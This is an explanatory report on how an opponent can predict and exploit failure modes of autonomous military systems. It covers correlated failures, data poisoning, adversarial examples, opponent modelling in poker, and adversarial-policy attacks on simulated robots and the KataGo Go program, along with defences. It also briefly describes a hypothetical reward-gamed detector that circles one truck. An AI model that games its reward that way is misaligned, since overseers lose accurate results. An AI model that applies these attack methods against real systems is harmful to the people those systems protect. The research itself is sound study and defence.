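# Anticipating and exploiting failure modes of an adversary's autonomous systems

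## What is a failure mode, and how can an opponent use one?

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, senses its surroundings and chooses actions without a person directing each one. Armed forces have had such machines for decades. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a shipboard gun, entered service in the 1980s, and both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person, as Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026).

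A failure mode is a repeatable way that a system goes wrong under identifiable conditions. If a clock stops whenever the temperature drops below freezing, for example, anyone who knows this can stop the clock by putting it in a freezer. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that struck a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the case to illustrate how software contributes to military accidents. The Patriot's timing error grew with every hour the battery ran without a restart, so the condition that led to the failure could have been identified in advance. Iraq did not need to know about the error for the Scud to get through, but an opponent who did know could have planned an attack around it.

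The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, uses the term counter-autonomy for measures to defeat an opponent's autonomous systems. Counter-AI covers measures aimed at the data, models or computing behind an opponent's AI, whether or not that AI runs an autonomous machine.

### Automated, autonomous and decision-support systems

People use "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" for increasingly complex systems, but Scharre (2016) acknowledges in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that there are no clear boundaries between them. It is more useful to ask which decisions a person has made before the machine takes over.

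Two anti-radar weapons show the difference between automated and autonomous systems. The HARM missile is automated, though Scharre calls it semi-autonomous. A person picks a known or likely radar and launches the missile, which homes in on the radar during a flight of about four and a half minutes. The Harpy is autonomous. It can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, search a wide area and dive into a radar it finds, so its operator needs to know only roughly where enemy radars might be. Even if both weapons carried the same flawed seeker, the Harpy would be riskier, because it has more time and more ground in which to meet a situation its designers did not foresee.

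A decision-support system is software that sorts information or proposes actions for a person, who decides. One example is the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command has used in recent operations. Horowitz and Kahn insist that such software is not a weapon system.

Official definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on the operator's role. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if the operator can override it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that this definition depends little on technical sophistication, so a simple machine can qualify and a sophisticated one can fall outside it. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which meets under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional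 Weapons, has used a similar test. Its *Rolling Text* (2025) still counts a weapon as autonomous when a person has set the parameters of its targets. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's statement to a UN preparatory committee.

The American wording may change again. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Horowitz and Kahn think it is a mistake to look for a yes-or-no line, since autonomy comes in degrees. An opponent can ignore most of this argument, because software that never fires a shot can still show the wrong target to a person who does.

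### How a model learns, and where the learning stops

Older systems run on rules that engineers wrote. Many newer ones contain a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. To build a model that recognises ships, engineers collect thousands of photographs and label each with the right answer. A training program runs a photograph through the model, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the numbers to bring the output slightly closer to that answer. After enough rounds, the model gives right answers on those photographs, and usually on new photographs that are similar to them.

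That procedure doesn't determine what answer the model will give for a picture unlike any it was trained on, but the model will give one anyway. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, uses the ship example to explain brittleness, where the model may work very well within certain bounds but fail when a change in the weather puts the image outside them. Engineers call the underlying problem distributional shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

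The training program also cannot distinguish causes from coincidences. Puscas imagines a ground vehicle whose navigation model was trained on data in which trees mostly appear next to warehouses. The model may come to rely on that pairing, and nobody would notice until the vehicle reached a place with trees but no warehouses.

Models often don't signal low confidence when they make a mistake. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which an image classifier identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines.

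That experiment is old, and models have improved a great deal since. Puscas notes that large language models generalise better than earlier systems but bring their own safety problems. But weapons do not usually carry the newest models. Horowitz and Kahn write in their Council on Foreign Relations article that autonomy in weapons often rests on older approaches or on computer-vision models, and software that runs on the weapon itself has to be narrow. So the 2010s research on brittleness remains more relevant in this field than in most.

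### Random error and repeatable error

An overall error rate doesn't show whether a system's errors follow a pattern, which is what an opponent most wants to know. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose that engineers ask separately how often a system gives an unacceptable answer and whether those answers have a "persistent structure". Two systems can have the same error rate but differ completely in the structure of their errors.

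Suppose that each of 1,000 identical machines has a 2% chance of failing on a given day, and that the failures are independent, meaning that one machine's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. The expected number of failures per day is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so most days would have between 15 and 25 failures. A day with no failures would occur about once in 600 million days.

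Now suppose that all 1,000 machines share one flaw, and that a condition present on 2% of days triggers it. All the machines fail on those days, and none fail on the rest. The average is still 20 failures a day (0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1,000), but the standard deviation is 140. This is correlated failure, in which many copies of a system fail together because they share the same flaw.

Real fleets lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two machines, n the number of machines and p the failure rate, the variance of the total number of failures is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With 1,000 machines, a correlation of 0.05 raises the standard deviation from 4.4 to about 32.

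The owner can easily miss a shared flaw. Testing one machine a day for years will show a failure rate of about 2% whether or not the machines share the flaw. If the owner instead tests the whole fleet on a single day, there is a 98% chance that every machine in a fleet with the shared flaw will pass, which will probably reassure the owner.

The two fleets give an opponent very different opportunities. When failures are independent, there is no single condition the opponent can create to cause them all. The opponent can try to wear the machines down one by one, but that is ordinary fighting. In the fleet with the shared flaw, the 2% is only how often the triggering condition arises by chance. If the opponent has an even chance of producing that condition on the day of a battle, the expected number of failures rises from 20 to 510.

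The figures are invented, but something close to the all-or-nothing case has happened. Scharre reports that eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems at once when they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would behave there. No opponent caused this failure, and an opponent can't move the date line to cause it elsewhere, so a repeatable failure is not necessarily one an opponent can use.

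### Where failure can enter

A model is only one part of a machine. Arnold and Toner (2021) warn in *AI Accidents* that a fragile model can cripple the larger system, and the other parts have weaknesses too.

Training data is the earliest source of failure modes. Gaps and coincidences in the data carry over to the model and to every copy of it. An opponent can also introduce flaws through data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from.

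Sensors fail in fog and glare, and opponents have long fooled them deliberately. A decoy is an object that looks like a target to a sensor. Jamming drowns out a signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Machine learning has added the adversarial example, an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. The model may make mistakes that no person would. In an early essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks cites a classifier that labelled a turtle as a rifle and road vehicles that a few pieces of tape could send into the wrong lane.

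The decision rule, which turns a system's picture of the world into an action, can be wrong even when the picture is right. Puscas gives the hypothetical case of a system that is rewarded in training for each military truck it detects, and ends up circling a small area and detecting the same truck repeatedly. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and reward, an agent's decision rule is called its policy. Researchers have trained adversarial policies solely to beat one particular agent by provoking its mistakes.

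A broken or slow communications link makes a failure last longer because it delays a person's correction. Scharre measures the danger of a machine by the damage it could do before a person can correct it. The American directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits of time and area to stop or to obtain further input from its operator. Without a link, the weapon can only stop, which is the safe outcome but may also be what the opponent wanted.

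The human supervisor can also fail. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed its crew. The Patriot's software had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the radio system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves did not work. The operator, whose approval was required to fire, accepted the software's identification and approved the shot. Army investigators later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

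Scharre argues that people protect a force against mass failure, because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. His own Patriot evidence should temper that claim, since operators who share a training course and a habit of deference also make correlated mistakes, though less so than copies of a program. His stronger argument is that people can stop. The Patriot crews regained control once they saw that something was wrong, whereas a fully autonomous battery might have kept firing.

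Supervisors can also err in the other direction. Larwood and colleagues distinguish misuse, where a person acts on advice without understanding it, from disuse, where a person ignores good advice after a run of bad advice. Danks worries about cases where software sifts more surveillance data than people could ever look at, which leaves the supervisor little chance to do either. An opponent who misleads the software then also misinforms the commander, who is still nominally in charge.

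### Misleading a machine and breaking into it

In 2015 two hackers showed that they could break into a car through flaws in its software and remotely control its transmission, steering and brakes. The tape on the road is different because nobody touched the vehicle's computer and every part of it worked as its engineers intended. Scharre calls exploiting predictable behaviour in this way "behavioral hacking".

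His civilian example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. Five years later the US Justice Department charged a London trader with market manipulation. According to the government, the trader placed orders that other traders' programs would react to, and he didn't need access to the programs to do this. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

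The distinction matters for defence because passwords, encryption and intrusion alarms don't stop an opponent who never breaks in, and the machine's own logs may show normal operation throughout. Repair is also harder. An engineer can fix a software vulnerability without redesigning the system, but changing a response that is part of the design means changing the design itself, which may remove the benefit the response was meant to provide. Data poisoning can fall into either category, since it may require a break-in or only leaving corrupt data where the other side will collect it.

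The Department of Defense's directive uses "failure" to cover coding errors and human error as well as enemy cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys. This makes sense for the system's owner, because a missile that hits the wrong ship does the same harm whatever the cause. The cause matters more to an opponent, who needs access to the system to exploit some failures and knowledge of it to exploit others.

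Knowledge of a failure mode may be easier to get in war. Danks points out that adversarial examples take careful preparation, so people could reasonably hope never to encounter one by accident in everyday life. Armed forces, though, prefer to send machines into places too dangerous for soldiers, where the other side has the most control over the surroundings and the most reason to prepare them.

To exploit a failure mode, an opponent first has to predict the failure from outside, in a machine that someone else built and keeps secret. The opponent then has to cause the failure at a useful time and place, even though the owner may already have noticed the problem and changed the software. If this works, the machine may simply miss. It may also hit something nobody meant to hit and set off inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side crossed a line without knowing or intending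 it. The stakes are highest where the machine helps protect a second-strike capability, which is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

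## How can one side predict what another side's machine will do?

Game theorists and AI researchers call this problem opponent modelling. A model uses observations of an opponent to predict such things as its next move, style of play or goal. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys the methods. It mentions military and security systems as an application, but most of the research it covers comes from board games, poker, robot football and video games, where researchers can easily run another match.

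### Four ways to model an opponent

The most direct approach is to estimate the opponent's policy from its behaviour. In the oldest version, from 1951, the modeller counts the opponent's past moves and expects the same frequencies to continue. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program repeats the cycle rock, paper, rock, scissors. The count will correctly show that it plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each. But the count doesn't record the order of the moves, so the modeller can't see that the last two always determine the next one.

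The modeller usually doesn't know how much of the past matters, and looking further back takes far more data. With three possible moves per round, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves, and the modeller would need to see what the opponent does after each. So this approach needs a record of many actions and the situation in which the opponent took each one. It fails in situations where nobody has watched the opponent act.

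A modeller with less time can start from a list of known types, each a full description of how some opponent would behave, and update the probability of each type after every move. This can work after a few observations if the right type, or one close to it, is on the list. Suppose the list has two types, one that plays rock half the time and one that plays all three moves equally. Each rock multiplies the odds on the first type by 1.5, and each other move multiplies them by 0.75. Starting from even odds, 100 rounds against the cycling program bring the odds on the first type to about 361 to 1, so the modeller is more than 99% sure of the wrong type. Albrecht and Stone stress that the probabilities only compare the listed types with one another, so they can't show that the right one is missing. Statistical tests can reject a type that fits badly, but they don't show what should replace it.

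Inferring goals is called plan recognition. Someone who takes flour and eggs out of a cupboard may be making pasta or a cake, and the next item will help show which. The modeller needs to see a sequence of actions and have either a library of plans or a good description of the opponent's possible goals. The result is often a goal and a set of likely steps, but not their order. The method fails when the real plan isn't in the library. Most versions also assume the opponent doesn't know anyone is watching.

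Finally, the modeller can reason about the opponent's reasoning ("I think that you think that I think"). This requires knowing what the opponent wants and believes, and the computation grows quickly with each level. Reasoning through many levels may not be worth the extra computation. Albrecht and Stone cite a study in which human players reasoned 1.5 levels deep on average, and experiments in which artificial players gained no significant benefit from going beyond two levels.

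This kind of reasoning assumes that the opponent will choose its best action, as does some plan recognition. That assumption makes it harder to find situations where a machine chooses badly. Estimating the machine's policy from its behaviour avoids this problem but needs the most data.

### What a wrong prediction costs

A best response is the strategy that scores highest on average against a particular opponent. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the opponent plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, the best response is to play paper every time, which scores an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 a round.

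A policy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it, compared with the value of the game, which is what a player can secure against anyone. In rock-paper-scissors that value is zero, and playing at random secures it. The biased opponent has an exploitability of 0.25. A modeller who always plays paper to exploit that bias has an exploitability of 1, four times the opponent's, because the opponent can switch to scissors and win every round.

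If the bias was a trap, playing paper loses 1 per round. If q is the probability that the bias is real, always playing paper has an expected gain of 0.25q − (1 − q) per round, which is positive only when q is above 80%.

The modeller could hedge by playing paper with probability p and otherwise at random. This gains 0.25p if the bias is real and risks losing p if it isn't. But both shrink in proportion as p falls, so the modeller still needs to be 80% sure that the bias is real.

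Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a better hedge, called restricted Nash response. The modeller imagines an opponent who must follow the predicted strategy with some probability, which can be read as confidence in the prediction, and who is otherwise free to do anything. The modeller then computes the Nash equilibrium of this altered game, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) spells out, the free part of the opponent plays rationally and knows what the modeller believes. For the rock-paper-scissors example, the calculation gives three answers:

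| Confidence in the prediction | What to play | Gain per round if the bias is real | Largest expected loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | All three moves equally | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3 of the time, rock 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The strategy in the middle row keeps two-thirds of the gain with a third of the risk. Mixing paper with random play at the same risk would gain only 0.083, because random play includes scissors, which loses to an opponent who favours rock. Rock breaks even against that opponent and also protects against a switch to scissors. Johanson and colleagues proved that, in general, no strategy with the same worst-case loss as the one this method produces gains more against the predicted opponent.

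### How predictions held up in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested these ideas on seven programs that play a two-player form of Texas hold'em. They typically recorded five million hands of a program's play, counted what it did in each situation, and computed an approximate best response. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750.

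The best response to a badly flawed program called A60 won 2,170 a hand against it but lost 701 a hand against another program, A80. A60 beat all six of the best responses designed for other programs, so a strategy designed to beat one opponent can lose to another, even a very weak one.

Restricted Nash responses, with the worst-case loss set at about 100, won less against their targets but did far better against other opponents. The one aimed at A60 won 582. Across all eight opponents, the seven restricted Nash responses averaged about 56 a hand, and an approximate equilibrium strategy that ignored who the opponent was also averaged 56. Modelling a single opponent therefore brought no average advantage over modelling none, and most of the gains came against the modelled opponent or one closely related to it.

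The hedged strategies did better in combination. Johanson and colleagues built a player that used four of them and favoured whichever was doing best during a match. It won more than the equilibrium strategy did against two programs it had no model of. A similar player built from four plain best responses did poorly against those two programs.

Two of the programs used the same method and differed only in how long it had run, so they can roughly stand in for two versions of one product. A best response designed for one program won 75 against the other, about 30% less than the 106 won by a best response designed for that same opponent. The equivalent figures for restricted Nash responses were 105 and 111.

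The amount and source of the data mattered too. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009), restricted Nash responses based on fewer than 100,000 observed games won less and risked more as confidence in the opponent model rose. Even a million games of a program playing against itself were no use, because the program never entered many of the situations that a different opponent would create. Records of games against a crude player that never folded worked much better.

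Johanson and Bowling fixed much of this by setting confidence separately for each situation. In one version, confidence after n observations is at most n/(n + 1), so it can reach 50% after one observation and 90% after nine. The change made scarce data much less dangerous, but strategies built on 100 or 1,000 games gained very little.

### Limiting losses during a match

A player can also adjust the risk while playing. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) limited how much a rock-paper-scissors player could risk each round. The limit rose when the player's predictions worked and fell when they didn't. When they applied this to 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, 15 scored significantly better and none scored significantly worse.

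The method's guarantee is stronger over many rounds than over a few. It limits the worst expected loss to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, with one term per round. That comes to about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds, less than 1% of the total at stake, but 2.9 points over ten rounds, almost a third of the total.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) sets a stricter standard, under which the player's expected winnings must never fall below the value of the game. The player can risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. In rock-paper-scissors the player never gains anything to risk, because random play averages zero against every opponent. But in poker, a bad player loses chips even to someone who isn't trying to exploit them. In Johanson's tests, for example, the equilibrium strategy won 93 a hand from A60.

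Jeary and Turrini (2023) write in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that these guarantees normally require knowing the equilibrium in advance, which has limited them to small games. For larger games, they propose a weaker guarantee that the player will do no worse than the worst case of its own imperfect strategy.

### Copying an opponent from its play

A modeller can also train a neural network to imitate the opponent. Bui, Mai and Nguyen did this in four simulated robot contests in *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022). One network learned to copy the opponent's moves and passed its forecasts to a second network, which was learning to win. In a sumo contest between humanoid figures, the second network won 72% of bouts, compared with 36% for the best earlier method. When the researchers hid the opponent, the second network still won 66% using only the forecasts,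 while the earlier method won 1%. In a contest where one figure tries to run past another, the two methods did about equally well.

The opponent's policy stayed fixed, and the learner could play against it without limit. Bui and colleagues prove that a small change in the opponent's policy does limited damage to the learner's performance, but a large change can do severe damage. For example, a learner trained against an opponent that always plays rock will win every round with paper, then lose every round if the opponent switches to scissors.

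### How accurately do recent AI systems model opponents?

Another option is to describe the game in words to a language model and ask for a prediction. *EpiAgent* (2026) prompts a language model to state a belief about the opponent's type and style, and then to predict the opponent's move from the opponent's point of view.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested whether a model's beliefs about its opponent are accurate. They used a hide-and-seek game with two possible actions, in which the seeker wins by matching the hider's choice. The opponents were algorithms whose internal beliefs the researchers could read and check the model's answers against. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was given the opponent's actual beliefs, it chose the best action in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7% without them. When it had to infer those beliefs from the history of play, its squared error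 was about twice that of answering 50% every time. Stronger models have come out since and may do better, but these results suggest that inferring the opponent's beliefs was harder for GPT-5.4 than acting on them.

Xie and colleagues found a similar gap in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. After training, its forecasts of the opponent's next action had a typical error of about 11 percentage points when its input included the opponent's type and settings, and 23 points when it didn't. Further training on examples that often omitted those details reduced the 23-point error to about 18.

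Results against one opponent were also a poor guide to results against another. A model the researchers trained by reinforcement learning averaged 38 points per 50-round match as seeker against an opponent that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones. It averaged 1 point against an opponent that modelled other players, and lost about 9 points per match to GPT-5.4.

Specialised poker research has made steadier progress, though mostly in small games. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports a program that outperformed its baseline against every weak test opponent in two simplified forms of poker. In the larger of the two, it nearly held its own against an equilibrium player. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a method that calculates each counter-strategy's worst-case loss in the real game before using it, so the risk is known even if the model of the opponent is wrong.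 Still, Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls the effectiveness of opponent modelling in games with hidden information "quite limited" to date.

### What carries over to military rivals?

The mathematics of best response and exploitability applies to any contest, but armed forces lack most of the conditions that made prediction work in these experiments. No military gets a million engagements with an enemy's drones. In peacetime, the owner usually chooses the conditions under which a rival can watch them, so the rival's observations are closer to the self-play records that failed in poker. Provoking a reaction would reveal more, but Albrecht and Stone warn that exploratory actions can change the behaviour the modeller is trying to learn.

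Much of the relevant information is also hidden. An observer may see a machine turn without knowing which sensor reading caused it. Poker has a mild version of this problem, since players who fold don't show their cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) estimates that, against a typical simulated opponent, a player using only public information can prove about three-quarters of the profit that could safely be taken. In the worst case, the share was zero until the player could also use revealed cards. An observer of a military system may not know which of these cases applies.

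The owner can also change the software, and the rival may not find out until the prediction fails. Many modelling methods assume this won't happen. Albrecht and Stone classify a 2015 method for recognising behaviour in air combat beyond visual range as one that assumes the opponent's behaviour is fixed and free of randomness. The two related poker programs suggest that a prediction can remain useful after a minor update if the modeller hasn't relied too heavily on its being exact, but they don't give the same reason to expect this after a redesign.

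Deception may be the hardest problem. Unlike a poker program in a laboratory, an armed force that knows it is being observed has reason to mislead its observers, and might well show false behaviour. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) describes existing methods as often vulnerable to "deceptive adversaries". More observations of staged behaviour only make the modeller more confident in a wrong model. How confident the modeller needs to be depends on the stakes. If a correct prediction gains g and a wrong one loses l, acting on a prediction is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds l/(l + g). If l is twenty times g, the modeller needs to be more than 95% sure.

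Hedging is harder too, because the guarantees above mostly depend on a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain and there is a safe strategy to fall back on. War isn't zero-sum, because the same event can badly hurt both sides. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini) and *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extend the approach to games that aren't zero-sum, but both methods need a payoff table, which a commander doesn't have.

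Machines are easier to predict than people in some ways. If a thousand drones run the same software, observations of any of them are evidence about all of them. A rival also needs to find only one condition under which a machine reliably goes wrong, rather than predict everything it does. A rival who obtains a working copy can test it as often as they like until the owner changes the software, which removes the shortage of data and makes staged behaviour much less of a problem. Researchers who trained attacks on Go programs had this kind of access. Armed forces that lack it can try to approximate it with opposing forces that mimic the enemy's autonomous systems.

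## What do adversarial policies show about trained agents?

An attacker with a working copy of a trained agent can find its mistakes by training a second agent against it through trial and error, without modeling it first. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this method to beat simulated robots that had learned through self-play, or competing against copies of themselves. Researchers call the agent under attack the victim.

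### Turning a two-player game into a one-player problem

Gleave and colleagues start from a Markov game, a contest in which the next state depends only on the current state and on what both players do. In slightly simplified notation, its parts are:

- S is the set of possible states, such as every arrangement of two robots and a ball, and s is the current state.
- A and B are the actions open to the attacker and the victim, and a and b are the ones they choose.
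- T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that the next state is s′.
- R(s, a, b, s′) is the attacker's reward for the step.
- π(b | s) is the victim's policy, the probability that it chooses b in state s.
- γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less.

While the victim is still learning, π keeps changing and the attacker has a moving target. Once π is fixed, the attacker's problem has new transition probabilities:

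T₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b), where the sum runs over all the victim's actions b.

The victim's action no longer appears on the left, and it drops out of the reward in the same way. The result is a Markov decision process, in which the attacker is the only player and the victim is part of the environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then search for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward from the first step, r₁ is the reward from the second, and so on.

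For example, against a rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock, the three moves have different average scores, and the attacker only has to find the best one.

The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's policy π or the transition function T₁, but does need many attempts against a victim that doesn't change. Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption of a fixed victim by pointing out that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

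### Beating robots by lying down

The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker. A normal blocker, which had also learned through self-play, won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

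Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange behaviour would have had this effect. They used one blocker that moved at random and another that didn't move at all, and each won less than 1% of the time. So the runner coped with most unfamiliar behaviour, but not with the behaviour that training had found.

The researchers then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed value. The runner did worse against a normal blocker, which now won 78% of the time, but against the adversarial blocker it went from losing 86% of the time to winning 99%. The adversarial blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, rather than by getting in its way.

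The attack didn't work everywhere. In a sumo contest where the attacker lost immediately if it fell over, it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of bouts, less than normal opponents did. Attackers also did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots, where the victim receives 15 numbers about its opponent's joints instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of what it observes, but a comparison of two body types is weak evidence for a general rule.

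Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the retrained runner could no longer cope with normal blockers. Including normal blockers in the retraining mostly fixed this, though those blockers still won 57% of the time, up from 48%. New attackers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original had. They won by tripping the runner, which is closer to normal blocking, so the retraining may have removed the stranger weakness that the original attacker exploited.

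### A superhuman Go program that loses to bad play

The simulated robots were not very capable, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches through possible continuations before it plays. Programmers measure this search in visits per move.

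The first attacker used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the training against the repaired program, this time using about 14% of KataGo's training computing. The new attacker won in a completely different way. KataGo would form a large ring of stones, fail to see that the ring was in danger, and lose it. The strategy also worked against KataGo without the added rule:

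| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last row covers only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate there could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%, but even the low end is a very poor result for a program that no human could normally beat.

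KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changed that estimate only one move before it lost the ring. Monitoring its confidence would have given almost no warning.

The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Go players therefore can't be ranked in a single order where each player beats everyone ranked below them.

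Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the study's authors, learned the strategy from the attacker's game records. Playing without computer help on a public server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo.

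Other people have since used the strategy against several other top Go programs. The attacking program did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A person who understood the weakness could adapt the strategy to a related program without having a copy to train on.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before a deliberate search found them.

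### Three defences

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of its 50 games against one later version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against a version from May 2023 at 4,096 visits.

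Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo with this training, along with two other defences, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was nine rounds in which an attacker trained against KataGo and KataGo then trained against the attacker. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

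| Defence | Against earlier attackers | Against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Beat the previous round's attacker in over 95% of games at 256 visits | Lost 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker at 512 visits | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

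Most of the successful new attacks still used a ring. People could barely see the differences between versions and found them all about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one version often failed against another. One attacker also got KataGo to make a new kind of mistake, repeatedly giving away two stones for no benefit. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but it was less effective against deeper search.

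The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, an attacker trained separately with less than 5% of KataGo's computing won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Finding attacks during the nine rounds also took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Since defending against each known attack takes fairly little computing, Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

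A low win rate for one attacker doesn't prove that a defence works. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that one attacker won only 27% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits. A different attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version, which was stronger and had been trained for longer against such attacks.

The same difficulty has since appeared in research outside Go. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the attacker settings that work best against one agent are not the best against another, so testing with only a few attackers can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) reports that software agents in economic games did better after learning from past attacks, but the test used the same attacker that had supplied the examples,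 and KataGo's defences had also passed that kind of test.

Repeated retraining can also damage normal performance. In a civilian example, *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), controllers went through rounds of attack and defence, and one of them could no longer operate when the sensors were working properly.

### Teams, partial information and bystanders

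Go has two players who can both see the whole board. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studied simulated chases between small teams in which the attackers had only partial information. The victims were the pursuers, and their performance fell to between 52% and 59% of its baseline on average.

That baseline came from opponents that mostly moved in a straight line at a fixed speed, so any competent opponent might have lowered it. A comparison with opponents that had learned through self-play is more informative. In one setting, the pursuers caught at least one of those opponents in 92% of episodes, and at least one member of the adversarial team in 58%. The attack didn't reduce how often pursuers that followed simple hand-written rules made a catch. Retraining the victims was not enough to stop the attacks, but combining several policies helped moderately.

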